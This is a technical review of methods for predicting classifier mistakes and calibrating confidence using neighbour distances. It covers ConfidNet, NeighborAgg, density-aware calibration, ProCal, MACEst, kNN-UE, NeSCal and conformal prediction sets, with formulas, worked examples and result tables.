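Corbière, Thome and colleagues introduced ConfidNet in *Addressing Failure Prediction by Learning Model Confidence* (2019). They argue that the most useful number for finding mistakes would be the probability the network gives to the true class. Suppose a network is shown a picture of a cat and gives a probability of 0.6 to "dog", 0.3 to "cat" and 0.1 to "truck". Its softmax confidence is 0.6, but the true-class probability is only 0.3. When a prediction is right, the two numbers are the same, so using the true-class probability lowers the scores of mistakes without changing the scores of correct predictions.

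If the network gives the true class a probability above one half, no other class can have a higher probability, so the prediction is right. If it gives the true class less than $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes, some other class must have more, so the prediction is wrong. Between these values, the prediction can be right or wrong.

The true class is unknown when the network is in use, so ConfidNet has to estimate this probability. It takes the classifier's internal features as input and outputs a number between 0 and 1. Corbière and colleagues first freeze the classifier and train ConfidNet to reproduce the true-class probabilities. They then separate the layers that feed ConfidNet from those that feed the classifier, so that tuning the confidence estimate doesn't change the classifier's predictions. They also tried training ConfidNet just to tell right predictions from wrong ones.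 *Confidence Estimation via Auxiliary Models* (2020), which describes the same design, reports that making ConfidNet deeper did not improve it.

ConfidNet needs labelled data only during training, whereas the trust score still needs its reference set afterwards. But if the classifier gets nearly all its training examples right, ConfidNet has very few low probabilities to learn from.

Xiong and colleagues keep the neighbours and learn how to use them. Their method, NeighborAgg, finds the $K$ nearest training examples in each class and turns each distance $d$ into a similarity, $e^{-d}$. With ten classes and $K = 10$, this gives a list $h$ of 100 similarities. The classifier's ten class probabilities form a second list, $p$. The method combines the two with learned weights:

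$$t = \text{softmax}\bigl(W^{\top} \sigma([W_h h \,\|\, W_p p])\bigr)$$

Here $W_h$, $W_p$ and $W$ are tables of weights, $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function and the double bar joins two lists into one. The result $t$ has one entry per class, and the entry for the predicted class is the confidence score. Xiong and colleagues fit the weights on a labelled validation set, training them to give the true class a high value.

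They compared the method with softmax confidence, the trust score and ConfidNet. The table shows the AUROC in per cent for some of their tests, averaged over five runs. The first three rows cover tests on tabular data and the others cover tests on images.

| Dataset and classifier | Softmax confidence | Trust score | ConfidNet | NeighborAgg |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, logistic regression | 85.3 | 95.8 | 90.8 | 99.1 |
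| Letters, neural network | 90.7 | 88.5 | 79.9 | 95.0 |
| Credit-card default, neural network | 69.0 | 60.2 | 67.8 | 69.7 |
| MNIST | 90.5 | 96.4 | 92.1 | 96.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 91.3 | 91.3 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 83.7 | 87.0 | 86.6 | 87.5 |

NeighborAgg had the highest or joint-highest AUROC in all six rows. On the images, its lead over the trust score was at most about half a point, which is within the variation between runs. Learning the weights mattered more on tabular data, where the trust score was sometimes well behind softmax confidence. The learned weights also vary by class. On Landsat, a dataset of satellite measurements, classes with large weights on their neighbours tended to have small weights on their class probabilities, with a correlation of −0.90.

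NeighborAgg is in effect a second classifier, because it outputs a value for every class and is trained to identify the true one. Its large gain on letters with logistic regression may therefore have arisen for the same reason as the trust score's early gains on tabular data: neighbours classify better than the model under test. Some of the gain with the neural network did not depend on neighbours. Temperature scaling, which uses only the logits, raised the AUROC on letters from 90.7% to 93.8%.

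The trust score's advantage on CIFAR-10 is harder to reconcile with the results of Jiang and colleagues, who found little or no advantage with a network that was 93.56% accurate. Xiong and colleagues' network was probably much less accurate. They also tested Mahalanobis distance, which takes into account how the features vary together, and it ranked the CIFAR-10 predictions only slightly better than chance. A random ranking has an average precision about equal to the share of predictions that are right. Mahalanobis distance had an average precision of 82.9%, which suggests that the network was right only about 80% of the time.

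The neighbour search itself was fairly quick. For 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, it took 14 seconds on a graphics processor and 46 seconds on an ordinary processor. An 18-layer network took 47 seconds to classify the same pictures.

### Adding a distance to softmax confidence

The 2022 comparisons left open whether a distance helps when the network is already accurate. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) tested this with an 18-layer network trained on CIFAR-10. The network classified 92.92% of the test pictures correctly and made 708 mistakes. *ShiftGuard* compared softmax confidence, the entropy of the class probabilities, a distance, and two combinations of these.

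The distance is simpler than a trust score and ignores how close a picture is to any other class. Gogulapati passed 1,000 labelled pictures through the network, kept the 931 it classified correctly, and averaged their penultimate-layer representations within each class. The score is the distance from a new picture's representation to the average for its predicted class, after the 512 features are put on a common scale. Gogulapati then used a logistic regression, fitted on another 1,000 pictures, to combine the scores.

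The test also measured how many predictions a user could accept while keeping the error rate below 5%. Gogulapati used up to 1,000 further labelled pictures to choose a threshold, and kept the threshold only if a statistical bound put the error rate below 5%. The bounds had to hold simultaneously, with 95% confidence, for all 315 combinations of score, threshold and number of pictures.

| Score | AUROC | Mistakes among the 5,000 most trusted | Accepted, 250 labelled pictures | Accepted, 1,000 labelled pictures |
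|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 92.3% | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Entropy | 92.3% | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 | none | 62.0% |
| Softmax confidence and entropy | 92.4% | 8 | 70.8% | 84.8% |
| All three | 88.1% | 34 | none | 80.6% |

Adding the distance lowered the AUROC by 4.2 points compared with the combination of softmax confidence and entropy (95% interval 3.5 to 4.9, from resampling the test pictures). The drop was greatest among the predictions that seemed safest, but when the user accepted 90% of the pictures, the two combinations let through almost the same number of mistakes, 286 and 282.

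A score that ranks predictions less well also needs more labelled data. With 250 labelled pictures, neither score that used the distance could meet the 5% limit at any threshold, so a user would have had to reject every prediction. The bounds were strict enough that the predictions accepted with 1,000 labelled pictures had an actual error rate of only about 2%.

Gogulapati suggests that the distance may be redundant, because a well-trained network makes its confident predictions for inputs near the centres of the classes. The rank correlation between the distance and softmax confidence was only moderate, at about 0.39, where 1 would mean that they put the pictures in the same order. Most of the variation in the distance was unrelated to confidence, and Gogulapati suspects that much of this unrelated variation was noise that didn't help to find mistakes.

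Redundancy alone can't explain the loss, since a score that only repeated softmax confidence would have left the combination about as good as before. Another likely cause is that the scores were combined with logistic regression, which optimises the accuracy of its probabilities, not their ranking. The average softmax confidence was 0.98, so most pictures had nearly the same value, and even a small contribution from the distance could change their order. The combination with the distance had a slightly lower calibration error than the one without it, 0.019 compared with 0.026, but ranked the predictions much worse. Gogulapati did not test either explanation.

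This result comes from one training run on one dataset, with one simple distance. A trust score might not fail in the same way, and Gogulapati lists it among the distances that still need testing under the same conditions.

### Why distance often repeats softmax confidence

A simplified case shows how a final layer can already contain the comparison that a trust score makes. Suppose that all classes are equally common and that the penultimate-layer representations of each class form a round cluster, normally distributed around a centre $\mu_i$ with the same spread $\sigma$. If $d_i$ is the distance from an input's representation $x$ to the centre of class $i$, the probability of that class is

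$$P(i \mid x) = \frac{\exp(-d_i^2 / 2\sigma^2)}{\sum_j \exp(-d_j^2 / 2\sigma^2)}, \qquad d_i^2 = \lVert x \rVert^2 - 2\mu_i \cdot x + \lVert \mu_i \rVert^2$$

The term $\lVert x \rVert^2$ is the same for every class and cancels. This leaves a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is what the final layer of a network computes for each logit. If training has fitted that layer well, the softmax confidence already compares the distances to the classes.

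The cancelled term contains the information about how far the input is from everything. In the table, $\sigma$ is 1 and the cat and dog centres are 3 apart.

| Distance to cats | Distance to dogs | Softmax confidence in "cat" | Ratio of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 2.45 | 0.92 | 2.45 |
| 2.00 | 3.00 | 0.92 | 1.50 |
| 10.00 | 10.25 | 0.92 | 1.02 |

The ratio of distances, which serves as the trust score here, differs across three inputs that have the same softmax confidence. But as long as the clusters have this shape, all three predictions have the same 92% chance of being right, so the ratio does not help find mistakes. It becomes useful when the assumptions fail. An input at a distance of 10 would almost never come from either cluster, so it is probably something unfamiliar, and the 92% is unreliable.

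Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, measured the redundancy directly on networks trained on ImageNet. They compared the distance to training examples of the predicted class with the distance to all training examples. On a Vision Transformer, using only the predicted class raised the AUROC for finding mistakes by 5.6 points when the distance was used alone. When they combined each distance with softmax confidence, the gain shrank to about 0.2 points on every network they tested. This is stronger evidence of redundancy than a correlation, because it measures how much restricting the distance to the predicted class improves a score that already includes confidence.

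Shin and Kim then looked for the part of a distance that is not redundant. Their method, CANARY, removes the 512 directions in which the penultimate-layer representations vary most, since these contain most of the differences between classes. In the remaining directions it measures the distance to the 100th-nearest training example of the predicted class, using only examples that the network classified correctly. It converts this distance and the softmax confidence into percentiles, $s_r$ and $s_m$, so that a high value of either supports the prediction, and combines them:

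$$S = w \ln s_m + (1 - w) \ln s_r$$

They choose the weight $w$ that gives the highest AUROC on ordinary validation images. If the distance is useless, $w$ can be 1, and the score then ranks predictions as softmax confidence does. Gogulapati's logistic regression was not fitted to rank predictions, so a useless distance could make its ranking worse than softmax confidence's.

Measured by AUROC, CANARY did at least as well as softmax confidence in 379 of 385 tests on five networks, and its largest loss was 0.02 points. The tests used corrupted ImageNet pictures and natural changes, such as difficult photographs and artistic versions of the same objects. Many of the gains were small, and the weight guards against doing worse than softmax confidence, so the number of tests without a loss is less impressive than it looks.

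The gains were larger where softmax confidence ranked mistakes poorly. One comparison used two versions of the same Vision Transformer that differed only in how well their softmax confidence ranked mistakes. The version that ranked them worse gained 0.42 points, and the other gained 0.08. The largest gains came on the natural changes, where the pictures resemble the training data less closely.

This fits the older results reasonably well. Distance added little for the accurate CIFAR-10 networks of Jiang and colleagues, but more for the apparently weaker one of Xiong and colleagues. It can also help when the neighbours are looked up in a second network, as Mandelbaum and Weinshall did. But a weak network is not enough for a gain, because on TissueMNIST and RSNA the representation separated the classes so poorly that the distances became unreliable.

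### Distances that ignore the classes

A distance can also fail to identify mistakes even when it doesn't repeat the network's confidence. In *When should we trust the annotation?*, Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues (2026) studied a network that identifies molecules from mass spectra, which record the masses of a molecule's fragments. The network predicts which of 4,096 structural features the molecule has, then ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match. An ensemble of five networks ranked the correct molecule first for only 13.1% of the 17,556 test spectra, so a way to reject doubtful answers would be valuable.

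Jürgens and colleagues took the penultimate-layer representations from one member of the ensemble and computed two distances. The first, which they call a deep k-nearest-neighbour distance, is the average distance to the 100 nearest training spectra. Unlike DkNN, it does not use the neighbours' labels. The second is the Mahalanobis distance to the centre of all the training spectra. The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, rescaled so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

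| Score | Correct molecule ranked first | Correct molecule in the top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Entropy of the ensemble's candidate probabilities | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.390 |
| Neighbour distance | 0.985 | 0.929 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.977 | 0.893 |

Both distances performed close to random, and counting the candidates worked far better. Jürgens and colleagues also varied the number of neighbours, the number of dimensions and the training loss. The best result from this search was 0.886, compared with 0.30 for the probability of the top candidate.

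Jürgens and colleagues point out that training arranges the representation to predict structure, which need not separate easy spectra from hard ones. A very familiar spectrum may still have several candidates with almost the same structure, while an unusual spectrum may have only one plausible match. Redundancy can't explain the distance's lower score, because a distance that repeated the confidence would have scored about as well as the confidence.

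An ordinary trust score would not have solved the problem because no molecule appears in both the training and the test data, so a test spectrum has no training examples of its correct answer. The useful comparison is between the candidates. The closest counterpart to a trust score here is the difference in similarity between the best and second-best candidate. It reached 0.439 when the correct molecule had to come first, without looking up any training spectra.

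## Density-aware calibration: from neighbour distances to probabilities

Neither a trust score, which can exceed 1, nor DkNN's credibility, which is a p-value, is the probability that a prediction is correct. To turn distances into probabilities, a method has to compare the distances with results on labelled held-out examples. *Beyond In-Domain Scenarios* (Tomani, Waseda et al., 2023) did this for deep networks with density-aware calibration (DAC), which lowers a network's confidence when an input lies far from the training data.

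### Ways to get a probability

The simplest way to turn a trust score into a probability is a lookup table, a method called histogram binning. Suppose a hospital has 2,000 labelled scans that were not used in training, and 200 of them have trust scores between 1.8 and 2.2. If the network classified 170 of those 200 correctly, a new scan with a trust score of 2 gets an 85% probability of being classified correctly. Isotonic regression refines this method by fitting a step function that never decreases as the score rises.

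Both work with any score, but a table based only on trust scores does not use the network's softmax confidence, which is often better than a distance for identifying mistakes. DAC keeps the confidence but uses distances to rescale the logits it is computed from. Proximity-informed calibration estimates the accuracy for each combination of confidence and distance. MACEst computes a probability from the neighbours alone.

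### Why one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/T)}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/T)}$$

The user chooses the $T$ that gives the lowest loss on held-out labelled data. A value above 1 lowers every confidence, and a value below 1 raises them. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a confidence of 0.94 when $T$ is 1 and 0.74 when $T$ is 2. Every input with those logits gets the same confidence, whether it resembles thousands of training examples or none.

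This can leave large errors even when the average is right. Suppose a network produces the same logits for two kinds of scan. Scans from the hospital's usual machine make up 90% of the held-out data, and the network is right on 95% of them. The rest come from an unfamiliar machine, and the network is right on 55% of those. Overall accuracy is 91%, so temperature scaling sets the confidence to 91% and the expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. If unfamiliar machines later produce half of the hospital's scans, accuracy falls to 75% but the confidence stays at 91%.

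A method that distinguished the two kinds of scan would give them 95% and 55%, and would still be calibrated after the purchase. But it too would lose its calibration if the network became less accurate on one kind of scan, for example because a machine developed a fault. Calibration on held-out data from one distribution carries over to another only if inputs the method cannot distinguish are equally likely to be classified correctly in both.

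In *MACEst*, Green, Rowe and Polleri (2021) trained a random forest, a classifier that combines the votes of many decision trees, on the MNIST digits. They calibrated it with temperature scaling and three other standard methods, then tested it on 10,000 images of random noise. Most of the calibrated confidences were above 50%, and about 30% were above 80%. The trust scores did much better, with 95% of them at most 1.05. The rank correlation between the trust score and each method's calibrated confidence was about 0.8 on real digits but about 0.1 or lower on noise.

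Tomani and colleagues found that enlarging the clean validation set improved calibration on clean images but worsened it on heavily corrupted ones, even with DAC. They attribute the worsening to overfitting to the clean data.

### How DAC rescales the logits

DAC replaces the single temperature with a number that depends on the input:

$$p_k = \frac{\exp(z_k/S(x))}{\sum_{j} \exp(z_j/S(x))}, \qquad S(x) = w_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} w_l\, s_l$$

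Here $s_l$ is the distance from the input $x$ to its $k$th-nearest training example at layer $l$. The weights $w_1, \dots, w_L$ control how much each layer counts, and $w_0$ is a constant. If all the layer weights are zero, only $w_0$ remains and DAC is the same as temperature scaling.

To find $s_l$, DAC averages the layer's output over all positions in the picture and scales the resulting vector to length 1. It then measures the Euclidean distance to the stored training vectors for that layer. Tomani and colleagues used the distance to the 50th-nearest vector for CIFAR-10, the 200th-nearest for CIFAR-100, and the 10th-nearest among 1% of the training pictures for ImageNet. DAC doesn't use the neighbours' labels, so it needs labels only when the user fits the weights.

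In an example with one layer, where $w_0 = 0.5$ and $w_1 = 2.5$, two pictures have identical logits of 4, 1 and 0.

| Picture | Distance | $S$ | Rescaled logits | Class probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the training data | 0.2 | 1.0 | 4.00, 1.00, 0 | 0.94, 0.05, 0.02 |
| Far from the training data | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.33, 0.33, 0 | 0.61, 0.23, 0.16 |

The predicted class is the same in both rows, because dividing all the logits by a positive number does not change their order. DAC therefore never changes accuracy, whereas DkNN can override the network's prediction.

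Scaling the representations to length 1 limits how far the confidence can fall. Vectors of length 1 are never more than 2 apart, so in this example $S$ cannot exceed 5.5 and the confidence cannot drop below 0.48, however strange the picture. The scaling also discards each representation's size and keeps only its direction, so DAC cannot distinguish an unfamiliar picture from ordinary cats if their representations point the same way.

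Using every layer would be slow, so Tomani and colleagues chose layers spread through the network. In an 18-layer residual network (ResNet-18), they used the layer before the first block, the end of each of the four blocks, and the logits. In VGG-16, they used the logits and the five layers that reduce the image's resolution.

Density-aware calibration (DAC) fits its weights on ordinary validation pictures, 5,000 for CIFAR and 12,500 for ImageNet. It minimises the squared difference between the class probabilities and the correct answer, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the others. Layer weights cannot be negative, because a negative weight would raise the confidence of outliers. Since the fit includes no corrupted or unfamiliar pictures, the weights come from fairly small differences in distance among ordinary pictures, and DAC has to extrapolate when an input is much further away.

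In the networks that Tomani and colleagues examined, a few layers had most of the weight after fitting, and the logits layer was never one of them. DAC helped somewhat with only the logits layer, but considerably more with hidden layers. This is consistent with distance and confidence being redundant at the end of a network, because distances from earlier layers are less likely to repeat what the logits already contain. Adding every layer did not always improve the results further, which Tomani and colleagues again attributed to overfitting.

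### Calibration on clean and corrupted pictures

The main tests used 18 kinds of corruption, such as blur, snow and noise, each at five levels of severity. The table gives the ECE in per cent, averaged over clean pictures and all levels of corruption. BiT-M is a large residual network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, and ViT-B is a Vision Transformer.

| Dataset and network | No correction | Temperature scaling | DAC, then temperature scaling |
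|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 19.27 | 4.96 | 4.49 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | 34.41 | 11.54 | 6.49 |
| CIFAR-100, DenseNet-121 | 23.83 | 8.80 | 8.77 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 | 10.50 | 4.47 | 3.48 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | 11.71 | 7.17 | 4.40 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | 3.78 | 4.23 | 3.80 |

Temperature scaling alone produced most of the improvement in calibration on the first five networks, even though Tomani and colleagues fitted it on clean pictures. These networks were overconfident on both clean and corrupted pictures, so a single global reduction in confidence helped on both. DAC's additional gain ranged from large on VGG-16 to almost nothing on DenseNet-121. On the Vision Transformer, temperature scaling raised the average calibration error, and DAC only returned it to its original level.

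Tomani and colleagues also combined DAC with four more elaborate calibrators. Across 12 networks and five calibrators, adding DAC lowered the average ECE in 59 of 60 cases. The exception was a DenseNet-121 on CIFAR-100 with a calibrator that learns a flexible transformation of the logits, where the average ECE rose from 11.02% to 15.01%. One of the best results was for BiT-M with a spline-based calibrator, where DAC reduced the average ECE from 6.62% to 3.76%.

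The next table gives the change in ECE, in percentage points, from adding DAC to parameterised temperature scaling. It lists clean and heavily corrupted pictures separately to show where the gains come from. Parameterised temperature scaling uses a small neural network to set each input's temperature based on its ten largest class probabilities, so inputs with the same probabilities get the same temperature.

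| Dataset and network | Clean pictures | Most severe corruption |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | −0.37 | −0.94 |
| CIFAR-100, VGG-16 | +0.45 | −3.83 |
| ImageNet, DenseNet-169 | −0.14 | −1.79 |
| ImageNet, BiT-M | +0.06 | −1.87 |
| ImageNet, ResNeXt-WSL | +0.15 | −2.40 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B | +0.57 | −4.02 |

DAC made little difference on clean pictures, where it was slightly harmful for four of the six networks, but it helped every time on the most heavily corrupted pictures. Someone who expects only familiar inputs therefore has little reason to use it.

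DAC helped only slightly with new classes. Tomani and colleagues measured how well the calibrated confidence separated pictures of objects from 200 classes that are not in ImageNet from ImageNet pictures. With DenseNet-169 and temperature scaling, DAC raised the AUROC from 84.9% to 85.5%.

### Overconfidence in sparse regions

Xiong, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Proximity-Informed Calibration for Deep Neural Networks*, measured how common the underlying problem is. They define the proximity of an input from the average distance to its $K$ nearest neighbours in a held-out validation set, using penultimate-layer representations and $K = 10$:

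$$D(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} d(x, x_i)\right)$$

Proximity is close to 1 in dense regions and close to 0 in sparse ones. One study of 504 networks trained on ImageNet matched high-proximity pictures with low-proximity ones that had about the same softmax confidence. If confidence already accounted for proximity, the networks would be equally accurate on both groups. The difference in accuracy was statistically significant in over 80% of the networks, and in 72% after correcting for the number of tests. The networks were usually less accurate on the low-proximity pictures. Transformers tended to have a larger gap than convolutional networks of similar accuracy, and temperature scaling barely reduced the gap.

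ECE can miss this problem. In one of the paper's examples, a network gives every prediction a confidence of 70%. Half of the inputs have low proximity and an accuracy of 50%, and the other half have high proximity and an accuracy of 90%. The ECE is zero because the two errors cancel. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose measuring the gap between confidence and accuracy separately at each level of proximity before averaging, which gives an error of 0.2 here.

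Their correction, ProCal, comes in two versions. The first uses Bayes' rule to estimate the probability of a right prediction from the confidence $\hat{p}$ and the proximity $D$ together:

$$P(\text{right} \mid \hat{p}, D) = \frac{P(\text{right})\, f(\hat{p}, D \mid \text{right})}{P(\text{right})\, f(\hat{p}, D \mid \text{right}) + P(\text{wrong})\, f(\hat{p}, D \mid \text{wrong})}$$

The two densities $f$ describe how often each combination of confidence and proximity occurs among right and wrong predictions in the validation set. Suppose a network is right 90% of the time, and at a confidence of 94% and a low proximity, the density is 0.5 among right predictions and 3.0 among wrong ones. The corrected confidence is (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.0), or 60%. Because the method uses only two numbers per input, it avoids estimating a density in hundreds of dimensions.

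The other version suits calibrators such as histogram binning that output only a few distinct values. It sorts the validation examples into bins by both confidence and proximity, and moves each confidence part of the way towards the accuracy of its bin:

$$\hat{p}_{\text{new}} = \hat{p} + \lambda\,\bigl(\text{acc}(B) - \text{conf}(B)\bigr)$$

With the default $\lambda$ of 0.5, if a bin has an average confidence of 90% and an accuracy of 70%, the method lowers the confidence of each example in the bin by 10 points. Correcting only half the gap protects against bins with too few examples to estimate accuracy reliably.

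On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs in which many species have few pictures, ProCal reduced the ECE of a 50-layer residual network from 4.85% to 0.78%. Temperature scaling alone reduced it to 2.03%, and adding ProCal lowered it further to 0.70%. Adding ProCal to temperature scaling had a smaller effect on the calibration error that takes proximity into account, which fell from 2.34% to 1.43%.

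The gains were less reliable when the text came from a new source. Xiong and colleagues calibrated a language classifier on one set of sentence pairs and tested it on pairs from other genres. ProCal improved temperature scaling from 1.70% to 1.22%, but it made isotonic regression worse, from 0.88% to 1.43%. The corrected confidence depends on how accurate the classifier was on low-proximity inputs in the validation set, and inputs from a new source may be harder to classify at the same distance.

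### Local error rates

An input can be close to the training data and still be difficult, for example where two classes overlap. DAC and ProCal cannot measure this directly because they ignore what happened to the neighbours. MACEst checks whether the classifier got them right. For an input $x$ with neighbours $x_1, \dots, x_k$ in order of distance, it computes an error term and a distance term:

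$$\epsilon = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \neq y_i]}{d(x, x_i)}, \qquad \mathcal{K} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{d(x, x_i)}{i}, \qquad \sigma = \alpha\,\epsilon + \beta\,\mathcal{K}$$

The error term adds up the classifier's mistakes among the neighbours, with closer mistakes counting for more. The published formula uses a symbol that equals 1 for correct predictions, which contradicts the accompanying text, so the version here follows the text. The distance term grows as the input moves away from the data and eventually outweighs the error term. The error and distance terms are meant to represent aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, respectively.

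MACEst computes $\sigma$ for each class, divides it by the average over the classes, and applies a softmax to the negated results. Far from all the data, the classes have nearly the same $\sigma$, so their probabilities become nearly equal. The trust score approaches 1 there for the same reason. With ten classes, the procedure as described could never give more than about 25% confidence, so the description probably leaves out a scale factor.

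Green and colleagues choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to minimise the ECE on held-out data. They take the neighbours from a separate labelled set because a classifier makes unusually few mistakes on its own training examples. The method therefore needs four sets of labelled data: one to train the classifier, one for the neighbours, one to fit the parameters and one for testing.

On noise images, most of the MACEst confidences were low and many were around 10%, the right value for a guess among ten digits. MACEst's rank correlation with the trust score was 0.96 on real digits and 0.84 on noise. Some of this agreement arises because both scores depend on distances to the classes. Green and colleagues got more useful evidence by adding increasing noise to the test data. As the classifier's accuracy fell to about 10%, MACEst's average confidence fell with it, while that of the other calibrators levelled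 off at around 50%.

MACEst had no general advantage on ordinary data. Across seven datasets, its ECE was lower than that of temperature scaling on two, including MNIST (0.5% against 0.7%), and higher on five, though many differences were within the margin of error. All the experiments used random forests, and Green and colleagues left deep networks for later work, so these results do not show how well the method would work with neural representations.

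### Adding the neighbours' labels

Hashimoto, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2024), in *Efficient Nearest Neighbor based Uncertainty Estimation for Natural Language Processing Tasks*, combined DAC's rescaling with the vote that DkNN uses. Their method, kNN-UE, multiplies the logits by a weight that depends on the distances $d_i$ of the $K$ nearest training examples and on the number $A$ of them that have the predicted label:

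$$W = \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-d_i/\tau} + \lambda\left(\frac{A}{K} + b\right)$$

A small $W$ brings the class probabilities closer together. The parameters $\alpha$, $\tau$, $\lambda$ and $b$ are fitted on validation data, but the paper illustrates the formula with $\alpha = 0.5$, $\tau = 1$, $\lambda = 0.5$ and $b = 0.1$. With those values and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the extreme cases are as follows.

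| Neighbours | Share with the predicted label | $W$ | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| At distance zero | All | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| At distance zero | None | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Very far away | All | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Very far away | None | 0.05 | 0.37 |

Confidence is high only when the neighbours are close and share the predicted label. But because the two terms are added, agreement on the label can partly make up for distance. An input very far from all the training data still has a confidence of 0.77 here if its nearest examples share the predicted label. Multiplying the terms would prevent this.

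Hashimoto and colleagues trained a language model to classify film reviews from IMDb as positive or negative, then tested it on more film reviews and on restaurant reviews from Yelp. They looked up 32 neighbours using the final-layer representation. The table gives averages over five runs. Excess AURC is the area under the risk-coverage curve minus the area for a perfect ranking, so lower is better.

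| Method | ECE, films | ECE, restaurants | Excess AURC, films | Excess AURC, restaurants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 4.42% | 4.69% | 10.60 | 11.84 |
| Temperature scaling | 4.10% | 5.10% | 11.36 | 12.91 |
| DAC | 1.51% | 2.35% | 12.72 | 14.26 |
| kNN-UE without the label term | 1.33% | 2.23% | 9.36 | 10.97 |
| kNN-UE | 0.95% | 1.45% | 7.97 | 9.92 |

Distances account for most of the improvement in calibration, and the labels reduce the remaining error by roughly a third. DAC may have been at a disadvantage because Hashimoto and colleagues ran it on every layer of the model, which Tomani and colleagues had found could lead to overfitting. Hashimoto and colleagues suggest that fitting so many layer weights was difficult.

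The ranking results are less certain. With only two classes, temperature scaling cannot change the order of the predictions, so its excess AURC should equal that of softmax confidence. The differences of about one point probably come from separate training runs, so DAC's apparent loss of about two points could also be partly chance. Either way, its much lower ECE brought no visible improvement in finding mistakes. Similarly, in the ShiftGuard test, adding a distance slightly improved calibration but made the ranking worse. kNN-UE improved on both measures, which suggests that the neighbours' labels help more with ranking than their distances do.

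### Smoothing during training

All these results date from 2021 to 2024, and most concern networks that are now old. More recent work on local calibration includes LoCal (2026), which learns new logits that match the class frequencies around each input. NeSCal, introduced in *Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* (Horowitz and Gal, 2026), instead uses neighbours to change how the network learns, and looks up nothing when the network makes a prediction.

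After a warm-up period, NeSCal finds the ten nearest neighbours of each training example in the network's representation. It then adds a penalty to the usual cross-entropy loss whenever neighbours get different class probabilities:

$$L = L_{\text{CE}} + \frac{\lambda}{|E|}\sum_{(i,j)\in E} \text{JS}(p_i, p_j)$$

Here $E$ is the set of neighbouring pairs, and JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap.

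Horowitz and Gal also work out which errors this smoothing can correct. Suppose two neighbouring pictures each have a 90% chance of being classified correctly, but the network gives them confidences of 99% and 81%. Averaging the two makes both right. If the network gives both of them 99%, averaging changes nothing, and a global reduction such as temperature scaling is the better remedy. If the pictures really do differ in difficulty, smoothing can do harm. For two neighbours with the same predicted label, let $a_i$ and $a_j$ be the true chances of being right, and $e_i$ and $e_j$ the errors in confidence. Averaging lowers the expected squared error only if

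$$(a_i - a_j)^2 < \mathbb{E}\bigl[(e_i - e_j)^2\bigr]$$

where the expectation is over repeated training runs.

The experiments are consistent with this division of labour. Before any further correction, NeSCal's ECE was not especially good compared with other training methods, but after temperature scaling it had the lowest negative log-likelihood of the eight training methods in seven of eight image and tabular settings. On CIFAR-100 with a 50-layer residual network, its negative log-likelihood was 0.794, compared with 0.849 for ordinary training. The gains on text were small. Random pairs of examples worked less well than true neighbours in all three settings where Horowitz and Gal tried them, so the benefit does not come from smoothing alone.

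Under image corruption, NeSCal had lower ECE and negative log-likelihood than ordinary training in four of five settings. But the trained network doesn't measure how far a new input lies from the training data, so it cannot make the kind of correction DAC makes. The two can be used together. Horowitz and Gal applied five calibrators, including DAC and LoCal, to networks trained with each method and compared the best results. NeSCal had the lowest negative log-likelihood in six of the eight image and tabular settings.

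## Prediction sets built from neighbours: the DANCE method

A prediction set contains several labels and includes the true one at a rate the user chooses, such as 95%. DANCE (Doubly Adaptive Neighborhood Conformal Estimation), which appeared in February 2026, builds these sets from an input's nearest neighbours in the representation of a large pretrained network. At a target of 95%, its sets were much smaller on average than those of a version of DkNN, but at 90%, a standard method that doesn't use neighbours gave smaller sets than DANCE.

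### From p-values to sets

DkNN's p-values measure how well each candidate label fits compared with held-out examples, so they can be used directly to build a prediction set. The set consists of every label whose p-value is above a threshold $\varepsilon$, which is also the error rate the user accepts. In the earlier example, "cat" had a p-value of 0.2 and "dog" had 0.1. A threshold of 0.05 gives the set {cat, dog}, with a target coverage (the share of sets that contain the true label) of 95%. A threshold of 0.15 gives {cat}, with a target coverage of 85%.

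Ten calibration examples are too few for these rates to hold exactly. The strict p-values, which also count the new example, were 0.27 and 0.18, so both labels would stay in the set at a threshold of 0.15. No strict p-value can be below 1/11 here, so a threshold of 0.05 would always return every class. A user needs at least 19 calibration examples to exclude any class with a 95% guarantee.

The same procedure can work directly on the nonconformity scores. The user computes the score of each of the $n$ calibration examples for its true label and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\varepsilon) \rceil$-th smallest as the cutoff $q$. The set contains every label whose score is at most $q$. With 999 examples and a target of 95%, $q$ is the 950th smallest score.

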